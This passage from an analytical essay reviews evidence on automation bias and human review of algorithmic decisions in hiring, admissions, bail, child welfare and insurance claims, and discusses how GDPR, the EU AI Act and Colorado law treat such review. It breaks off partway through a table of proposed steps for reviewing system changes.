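The third column of the table shows that some people continued to make the AI's mistake after the AI was gone. The difficulty of the pictures can't explain this, because in the first experiment they misclassified only 3% to 5% of the equally difficult samples that the AI had classified correctly. If reviewers pick up a system's bias like this, an organisation can't rely on them to notice it later, or to provide unbiased decisions for training the next version.

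Knowing that the AI made mistakes was also not enough. The uninformed students in the first experiment estimated that 22% of its advice was wrong, close to the true 17%, yet they made the most errors. A warning may work because it comes at the start, before people have got used to agreeing. If so, it may wear off when reviewers see it every day for a year, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

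### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's. In a 2024 study by Ujué Agudo, Helena Matute and two colleagues, people judged defendants in a simulated court and received advice from a supposed AI either before or after giving their own judgement. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that forced people to think before accepting AI advice, including one that made them decide first. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply adding an explanation, but people liked them less. The researchers analysed several designs together, so their results are only partly about deciding first.

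Even so, the method might fail. Recording an answer first protects that answer from the AI's influence, but the reviewer still has to decide what to do if the AI disagrees.

Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 90%, each answer is either yes or no, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 18 of those, or about 69%. A doctor who always keeps their first answer will therefore be wrong in most disagreements, while one who always switches to the AI's answer gains nothing from having judged first. Judging first helps only if the doctor can tell when the AI is wrong, perhaps by looking at the case again or asking a colleague. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues already gave AI too little weight, and committing to an answer first could make people like them even more reluctant to change it.

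If reviewers record their answers before they see the system's, their organisation can also measure how accurate they are without it and how often they abandon a correct answer. It could do this for a sample of cases if doing it for every case would take too long.

### Explanations

Explanations have been a disappointing remedy, although seeing why a system made a recommendation should help a reviewer spot a bad reason. As Vicente and Matute note, Vaccaro and her co-authors found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and in some other studies explanations made people rely on AI too much. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when they received an explanation of how the algorithm worked and used it over several rounds.

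The explanations in the Commission's experiment put a plus or minus beside each of an applicant's characteristics, so professionals could see the generic AI marking some people down for being women or Italian. Yet those who used it rated it no less fair than others rated the fair AI. How much professionals said they had relied on the AI also did not predict how often they followed it. The experiment had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations made any difference. But either they did not make the discrimination obvious to the professionals, or the professionals did not object to it.

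Explanations differ in how easily people can check them. An AI that extracts emissions figures could highlight the table cell each figure came from, so a reviewer would see at once if it was from the wrong year. The plus signs in the hiring task did not help anyone check whether an applicant would be good at sums. I expect highlighting the source to help more, though none of these studies compared the two types of explanation. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, a registered plan for an experiment, would test something close to this by comparing teachers who see an AI's mark alone, teachers who also see a short rationale and the marking criteria, and teachers who see no AI mark.

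### Accountability and bonuses

Telling people that they will have to answer for their decisions has reduced errors in some experiments. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors if the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A similar 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and others found no significant effect on professional pilots, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. One explanation is that professionals expect to answer for their decisions anyway, so telling them so adds little.

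Financial incentives have been no more reliable. In the emissions study, a bonus for high accuracy had no meaningful effect, but having to type in a correction did. People may already have been trying their best, or the bonus may have been too small to change how they worked. Either way, making errors easier to report looks more promising than paying people to find more of them.

It also matters whom reviewers answer to. Gaudeul and her co-authors interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment, who generally saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Having to justify a hire to her manager may make a recruiter check the candidate's qualifications more carefully, but it gives her no extra reason to protect people whom the company's criteria unfairly exclude.

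### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from whether reviewers had evidence against the AI. In the tissue task, they could see from the picture that the AI was wrong, so a warning that prompted them to look could work. When the résumés were equally good, reviewers had much less evidence to find. In the face recognition study, they had evidence, but stricter settings left errors that were harder to see. A warning might have made those reviewers reject more true matches without catching many more false ones.

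The type of error seems to matter in some tasks and not in others. Teachers deferred more to AI when its mark was too harsh, perhaps because people expect a machine to be strict. But Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between an AI that diagnosed healthy patients as ill and one that did the reverse. Teachers could also compromise by moving a mark from 5 to 6 or 7, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no diagnosis. It is too early to conclude that reviewers generally let harsh decisions stand. If they do, the consequences for people refused benefits or loans could be serious, so the marking experiment is worth repeating with those decisions.

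Expertise gives mixed results because it helps only if it applies to the judgement in question. Recruiters' knowledge of recruitment probably doesn't help them guess from someone's age and income how many sums they can do. Experienced Python programmers, by contrast, seemed better at finding silent defects in Python code. Teachers are experts at grading, yet many left a mark too low when they only had to count the correct answers. Some may have thought that the five answers deserved unequal credit, but that should have affected both groups equally, so it can't explain why the AI label made a difference.

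### What laboratory tasks leave out

The most obvious difference from real work is how often the system is wrong. Every mark the teachers saw was wrong, as were nine out of 12 face matches and one in six of the tissue AI's recommendations. A reviewer whose system is wrong once in a hundred cases has much more reason to stop checking, as Bainbridge predicted, so the catch rates in these experiments could be too high. They could also be too low, because nobody lost a job or missed a diagnosis when a participant made a mistake, and a real doctor would presumably take more care.

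Experiments are also short. Participants in the second tissue experiment took about 14 minutes, and most people finished the face task within ten. Nobody had to review files for eight hours, satisfy a manager who wanted more cases closed, or keep working with a colleague whose work they had criticised.

Real reviewers can also often look for more information. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought their strength was assessing a candidate's particular situation, and they doubted that AI could judge an interview. The experiment gave them only an interview score and five other facts, which removed much of what they believed they could add. They also wanted to know how their decisions had turned out, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They may overestimate their own judgement, but an experiment that lets reviewers phone a referee would test it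 more fairly.

More realistic experiments are hard to arrange. Caliskan said it is "almost impossible" to get real hiring data because of privacy concerns, and that a laboratory lets researchers control the conditions carefully. Researchers also can't ethically plant wrong diagnoses for real patients unless somebody will catch them before treatment.

Participants also could not report a recurring fault to engineers. Someone who noticed that the tissue AI always misread the same type of sample could only correct each error as it appeared.

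## Human reviewers in working systems

Studies of reviewers at work are more realistic than laboratory experiments but harder to interpret, because researchers often can't tell afterwards which decisions were right.

### Two scores for the same applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used the fact that two equally good models can disagree about the same person. They worked with a highly selective US university that received 19,545 applications in its regular round for 2022. Applicants no longer had to submit standardised test scores, and the admissions office wanted another signal to help its officers decide which files to read first. The researchers trained one model on the previous year's applications and decisions, and a second on the previous two years'. Each model predicted an applicant's chance of admission and gave a score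 from 1 to 10.

The two models were about equally accurate overall, but their scores differed for 73% of applicants, by about two points on average. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which score the officers saw. This was easier to justify than deliberately showing officers a wrong score, because neither model was clearly worse.

Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the gap between the scores, as it should have if officers were following them. (The published breakdown by size of gap seems to have its plus and minus signs reversed for applicants whom the first model favoured, but correcting them doesn't produce a steady pattern either.)

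This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the university accepted only about 4% of these applicants. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point, but a one-point increase would still raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter, from 4% to 5%.

If the true effect is close to zero, the officers did keep an arbitrary difference between models from affecting admissions. They may have given the score little weight, in which case they would have ignored a useful score too, or they may have used it but discounted small differences. Lee and colleagues can't tell which. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but this would be true even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models predicted the university's own decisions.

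The experiment also doesn't show that officers can spot a bad score. Both models had learned from the university's past decisions, so any bias they shared would be in both sets of scores. The way the university used the scores probably helped the officers. They had recommendation letters that neither model had, and the university didn't advance or eliminate any applicant because of a score alone.

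### Recruiters who could look beyond the list

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact roughly 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared the gender balance of the results for 58,765 vacancies. Kaya works for Jobindex.

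Their measure is a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, so 1 means equal chances:

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together are "more than the sum of its parts", because recruiters who looked at the AI's list contacted a more balanced group than those who didn't. But recruiters chose when to look, often according to the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The AI's lists had an average ratio of 0.66 for vacancies where recruiters used them and 0.64 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.61 where recruiters didn't use them. The lists therefore differed between the two sets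 of vacancies by about as much as the recruiters' choices did, even though no recruiter had influenced the lists. The apparent benefit of combining people and AI could come entirely from differences between the vacancies.

The comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Recruiters who used the list chose a more balanced group than the AI's ranking would have, even though Jobindex hid names, photos and gender. They then found a still more balanced group by searching the database themselves. A reviewer who could only approve or reject the AI's suggestions would never have reached the candidates found by searching, just as the job site's case reviewer never sees the users whose alerts stopped.

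A more balanced list isn't necessarily a better one. The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone who had a CV online, whether or not they suited the vacancy. Jobindex also doesn't know who got the job. Candidates on more balanced lists were very slightly more likely to reply positively, so there is no sign that balance made the lists worse.

### Outcomes that nobody can see

When a court releases a defendant, it can later check a risk score's prediction, such as whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. When a judge detains a defendant, no one can see what that person would have done if released, so the decision can't be checked this way. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Banks have the same problem with applicants they turn down for loans.

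One solution is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) did this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* when they simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing tool. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that this kind of assumption ignores information that judges have and the algorithm lacks. If a judge detains a man because he has threatened a witness, released men with the same score are a poor guide to what he would have done.

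Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use differences between judges instead. They studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the US. By law these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before the case ends, which the researchers call misconduct. The method has four steps:

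1. The court assigns judges more or less at random within each shift, so every judge sees similar defendants.
2. Some judges release many more people than others. The lenient judges' cases therefore show how some of the people whom stricter judges detain would have behaved.
3. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate for all defendants. Repeating it for defendants below each risk score shows how the algorithm would do at different release rates.
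4. They compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If *M* is the misconduct rate among the people released, the effect of the judge's overrides is *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm), and a positive number means that the overrides made predictions worse.

The release rate has to be the same because a lenient judge isn't necessarily a bad predictor. Random assignment is also essential because without it, and with no assumptions about how detained people would have behaved, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have been worse than the algorithm.

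A randomised trial needs less guesswork. Suppose a court shows judges the score for 1,000 defendants and hides it for another 1,000, and judges release 700 people in each group. Of those released, 100 offend in the first group and 120 in the second. Because defendants are assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. When judges see the score, they must therefore detain about 20 more people who would have offended and about 20 fewer who would not have. Researchers can work out this difference without knowing how any particular detainee would have behaved.

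### Most judges' overrides made things worse

Angelova and colleagues found that the judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of 37,855 cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

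These figures depend on extending the line correctly. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. If that estimate is exact, only about 9% of the detained people would have committed misconduct, so the judges were detaining safer people than they released. But the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and at the top of its 95% confidence interval the detained people's rate would be about 20%. The researchers got similar results when they drew the line in several other ways, so the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

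The best 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the other judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. Years of experience made no significant difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

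Judges sometimes do at least as well as an algorithm. The only randomised trial of this kind tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used US risk score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial as the first in a real court. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that when the score's recommendations differed from the judges' decisions, the recommendations tended to be harsher. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the recommendations were also wrong more often than judges working without them. Judges who saw the score followed it in about 70% of cases, but their error rates were no different from those of judges who didn't see it. Presumably, they would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway.

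### Overrides that serve another purpose

Reviewers sometimes override a tool for reasons other than prediction. Judges in Virginia changed their sentences in response to risk scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found that they systematically departed from the recommendations, often by being lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. Sentencing judges are allowed to consider blame, and a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, even though leniency looks like a mistake if the only aim is to prevent reoffending. In the researchers' simulation, strictly following the tool would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

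Discretion can also add bias. The same Virginia judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites a study in which Kentucky judges more often ignored recommendations of leniency for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was part of a bail reform, but it widened the racial gap in releases and did not increase the total number of releases.

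Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. An earlier review of 22 observational studies found a noticeable drop in imprisonment, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a larger effect in a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%, perhaps because judges could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. If so, judges may follow a recommendation even when they don't believe it.

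### Child-welfare workers who saw faulty scores

The best evidence that case reviewers can catch a system's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. For a time, a technical error gave the model incorrect data for some calls, so it displayed wrong scores.

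Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied these calls in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score displayed. As Lee and colleagues summarise the result, workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The errors arose in real use, so the study is close to an experiment that would be unethical to run deliberately.

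The workers could do this because they had evidence besides the score. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the family's history in the county's records. If a family with years of serious reports had a score of 3, a worker could see that something was wrong without knowing anything about the model.

The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model would have produced with correct data, but the model could be mistaken about a child even with correct data. Workers still followed some of the faulty scores, and overriding a score did not fix the technical error.

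Later research in the same county found that workers also reduced a racial disparity. According to Lee and colleagues, Hao-Fei Cheng and others (2022) calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%. This is the opposite of what happened in Kentucky, though it doesn't show that each decision was right.

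### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica described a different kind of review at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna would pay for. When they didn't match, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who could sign a batch of refusals without opening any patient's file. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. In two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

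At that speed, all 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours. The insurer's doctors may have been better qualified than the workers in Allegheny County, and a patient's file might well have explained an unusual test, but 1.2 seconds is too little time to consult a file.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that PxDx didn't deny anyone care, because the check took place after treatment. That is true of the treatment itself, but a patient can still be left with the bill. Cigna's description of the software also makes the doctors' role harder to defend. If the decision is a mechanical match between two codes, a doctor's signature adds nothing to it, and the company would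 do better to have doctors examine the list of which diagnoses justify which tests. Choosing what goes on that list is a design decision, and a mistake in it would recur in every batch.

Patients sued Cigna in California, arguing among other things that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others go ahead. At that stage a judge decides only whether the patients would have a case if their allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

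### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

People often reject good advice, both in court and in the laboratory. The bail judges, like the recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment, would mostly have done better by following the algorithm. In both settings, people added most when they had relevant information that the system lacked, but not everyone who had it used it well.

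The findings differ on how easily AI can mislead people. In the laboratory, people copied a biased hiring system's preferences and repeated a diagnostic system's mistakes, but the admissions officers hardly reacted to the score they saw. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova reported in 2024 that people monitoring an algorithm in an experiment were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, the reverse of what happened in Allegheny County.

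Part of the reason is probably that the admissions officers had a whole file to read and nobody expected them to follow the score. This doesn't mean that professionals at work are generally safe from automation bias, since Cigna's doctors were professionals too. A small average effect in court could also hide some judges who follow the score too readily and others who reject it too readily.

### Why an override rate says little about quality

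Organisations often cite the share of recommendations that reviewers override, because they can count it without knowing any outcomes. A rate near zero might mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading. A high rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 150 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 180:

| | Wrong decisions corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Accuracy after review |
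|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Reviewer who recognises most errors | 120 | 60 | 91% |
| Reviewer who overrides at random | 27 | 153 | 72.4% |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 18%, the same as the bail judges. Angelova and her co-authors found a similar pattern in practice, where judges who beat the algorithm and judges who did worse overrode it about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that rewarded or discouraged overrides to improve its decisions would have affected both groups alike.

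In some workplaces the override rate is informative. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in which managers who more often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse recruits. But the researchers could tell this only because they had data on how long the recruits stayed in the job.

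## What the law asks of human review

Governments usually write human review into law in one of three ways. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stressed that people must be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven required the human contribution to be "meaningful". The survey covered only the review of individual cases. Some laws also cover the design of a system or later changes to it, but they rarely require anyone to show that reviewers catch mistakes.

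### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

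Regulators have tried to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by simply having somebody sign every decision. The UK's data protection regulator wrote in 2020 that a decision is not exempt from Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. According to some guidance in Green's survey, a decision should also count as fully automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often.

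That last test could do harm. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If an organisation has its reviewers override 5% of decisions to prove that they are involved, at least 400 of those 500 overrides will reverse correct decisions.

The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates scores for how likely people are to repay, and banks use them when they decide on loans. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if a bank's decision depends decisively on the score, the score itself counts as an automated decision. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, stress that this applies even if the person responsible at the bank has the power to decide otherwise.

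The ruling brings the company that designed the score within Article 22, which matters because the bank can't change the formula. But Article 22 still protects one person against one decision, so if SCHUFA changed its formula and thousands of people's scores fell, each person would have to complain separately. Article 22 does not require anyone to review the new formula before it is used, although Article 35 requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data.

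### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more of a system's life. It divides responsibility between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, four articles matter most here:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | What this covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | The design and later changes |
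| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can oversee it effectively | The system in use, including single cases |
| 26(2) | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | The system in use, including single cases |
| 27 | Public bodies and some other deployers | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | The decision to use the system |

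These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Article 9 comes closest to requiring change review. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes targeted job advertisements, so it would probably cover the job site's alert model, and the engineers would then have to consider the risks of their new rule. But they would be assessing their own work, and Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the rule cut off older or disabled users disproportionately, it might be discriminatory. Otherwise the engineers could record the risk as low even if the rule lost the site 9,000 applicants.

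### Making reviewers aware of their own bias

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first time EU law has explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, and it is the only one in the Act.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the Act for placing the duty on providers, who control only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases reviewers get, how much training they have and whether they answer for mistakes. A warning on the screen would have done little to help a Cigna doctor who was signing a refusal every 1.2 seconds. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26 can be read together as obliging deployers to act too. That seems sensible,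 but the Act does not state it explicitly.

A breach would also be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely shows that a reviewer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine working conditions and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Tests with seeded errors would provide better evidence, and a deployer could run them before any dispute.

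Even then, people may disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider has promised that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but a reviewer could reasonably see nothing unfair, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has no fixed percentage that would settle the question, because courts have relied more on context than on statistics.

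The focus on automation bias could also lead providers to encourage too much doubt. Reviewers would then override correct decisions, harming the deployer and the people affected. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment already rejected good advice about as readily as bad advice.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI and to cover all the relevant biases. I think they are right that awareness is too narrow an aim, because a lighter workload can prevent errors without raising awareness. Vicente and Matute's experiments with warnings suggest that awareness still has some value.

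Some systems will escape Article 14 altogether because providers may judge for themselves that a system on the Act's list is not high-risk. They may do so, for example, if the system checks decisions people have already made and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that such a system may influence people anyway, and that no authority checks the provider's assessment beforehand. However, a provider can't use the exemption for a system that profiles people, as the job site's model does.

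### Colorado's move from the system to the case

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, and would have made deployers run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Before it took effect, Colorado replaced it with a law that contains none of these duties, as the law firm Jones Walker explains in *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

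The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about things like jobs, loans, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. If the result is bad for the person, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must:

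- have the authority to change the decision
- have training in how to do the review
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have enough information to understand the tool's limits and the main factors behind its output
- not default to that output.

This definition should be easier to enforce than a duty to enable awareness, because a deployer's records can show whether a reviewer opened the file. Cigna's batch sign-offs would not meet it. But the law requires this review only after the decision and only if the person asks, so an insurer could still refuse claims in batches and wait for complaints. People have a right to correct false information about themselves, but not a prediction or score. If the data is right and the model is wrong, they depend on the review.

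The phrase "commercially reasonable" could considerably weaken the right to human review. Colorado adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, and National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the factors as potential harm, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that has trained few reviewers could cite a lack of qualified staff. But it must justify any refusal with specific evidence, so it can't simply say that reviews are expensive.

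Companies may also argue that a manager, not the tool, made the decision. An October draft of the rules addressed this argument by presuming that a tool had materially influenced a decision if the manager saw its score and the decision matched it. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a promotion tool that scores candidates, where the presumption would apply even if the manager had interviewed every candidate and read their files. As in the SCHUFA case, having a person make the final decision would not be enough to avoid the law.

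Colorado requires developers to notify deployers of "material updates", which include new default settings that are likely to affect the tool's output in a relevant way. A changed threshold could easily qualify. But the developer only has to give notice within a reasonable time, which could be after the change, and nobody has to review the change. The duty also doesn't apply to a company that builds a tool for its own use, as the job site did.

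The law may not cover the job site. It applies to decisions about access to employment opportunities, but it exempts search, advertising and product recommendations, and the site would probably argue that an alert is one of these. Even if the law did apply, a reviewer could restore alerts to each person who complained and leave the rule unchanged for everyone else.

Enforcement may not start on 1 January, because Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court decides that request.

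California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the two states' thresholds differ greatly, and that many systems may fall outside California's rules because the underlying privacy law applies only to certain businesses.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green opposes laws that rely on case review to make government algorithms safe. His argument has four steps:

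1. Most evidence suggests that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases, or make up for its rigidity.
2. Requiring them to do so therefore makes flawed systems look safe, and agencies adopt systems they should have rejected.
3. The requirement also moves blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it.
4. Agencies should therefore have to justify both the system and the proposed oversight before they use it.

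The first step in Green's argument is too strong as a general claim. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made things worse, but child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges. His conclusion needs only a weaker premise that the evidence supports well, which is that nobody should assume a particular kind of review works until someone has tested it.

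For the second step, Green uses a 2016 case, *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing if they used their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and one that does change sentences has to be good enough to justify the changes. This criticism of the court's reasoning is convincing, but it doesn't show that the court would have banned COMPAS if it had trusted judges less. The court might instead have allowed the tool without any warnings. A better test would compare what agencies adopt before and after an oversight requirement applies to them.

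Green describes how police in Detroit wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under the accuracy formula, reviewing such a system looks very worthwhile because there are so many errors to catch. Green concludes instead that the police should not use facial recognition at all. He adds that some systems would be unjust even with perfect reviewers, who would only make them harder to criticise.

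Under his proposal, an agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Algorithms are a poor fit for decisions that need a lot of individual judgement, and he would ban some uses. If people are to oversee the system, the agency would test whether they can, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the work. It would publish the results and could use the algorithm only after the public or an elected body had approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

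Such a process might have stopped Robodebt, because officials would have had to describe and defend income averaging in public. It is less suited to later changes, since a council can't vote on every new threshold. Tests before adoption could also miss problems that develop with use. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly. Contrary to Green's proposal, Colorado has dropped its impact assessments and kept case review.

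### Review as a chance to be heard

Green judges human review mainly by whether it improves decisions, but there are other reasons to have it. A woman whose benefits an agency has stopped may want somebody to listen to her and give her an answer, even if the decision stands. She may also have circumstances that no rule covers. Green himself accepts that some decisions need ethical judgement about an individual, and that automated decisions can deny people due process if they get no notice or no real chance to challenge them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may reflect a similar preference for human autonomy, even if that means occasional human error.

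This is a good reason to keep case review even where it does not raise accuracy, but reviewers must then do more. A doctor who signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds hasn't given the patient a hearing, and an official who must follow the score can't respond to unusual circumstances. Green's second and third steps also still hold, since a fair hearing can make a bad system look acceptable, and the official who conducts it can still get the blame.

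A right to contest a decision also helps only the people who use it. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 500 people, 20% of them ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of those refusals. Only 80 of the 500 would get their benefits. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that a remedy can come too late. The job site's losing group would be even worse off, because users whose alerts stop may not realise there is a decision to contest.

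Challenges can still expose a bad design, as Terry Carney's tribunal rulings on Robodebt did. If the law had required the agency to publish those rulings and either change the system or appeal, the rulings could have helped everyone with the same kind of debt.

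## How to structure review of a change

Few laws require anyone to review a change before it reaches people, so an organisation that wants such a review has to design it. The eight steps below are illustrated with the job site's proposal to stop sending alerts to users who score as unlikely to reply. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. The table gives the main basis for each step and an invented estimate of what the step would cost the site for this one proposal.

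| Step | Main basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort the change by severity, reach and reversibility | Judgement | 5 minutes |
| 2. Write down who could lose, with a forecast | Experiments on parts of the step | 5 hours |
| 3. Have someone outside the team challenge it | Case reports | 8 hours |
| 4. Set guardrail metrics by group | Field data | 8 hours and a larger test |
| 5. Release in stages with stop conditions | Field data for the tests, judgement for the stages | 4 hours and three months' delay |
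| 6. Give a named reviewer power to halt | Case reports | Some needless halts |
| 7. Offer notice, appeal and repair | Case reports and judgement | 8 hours plus any appeals |
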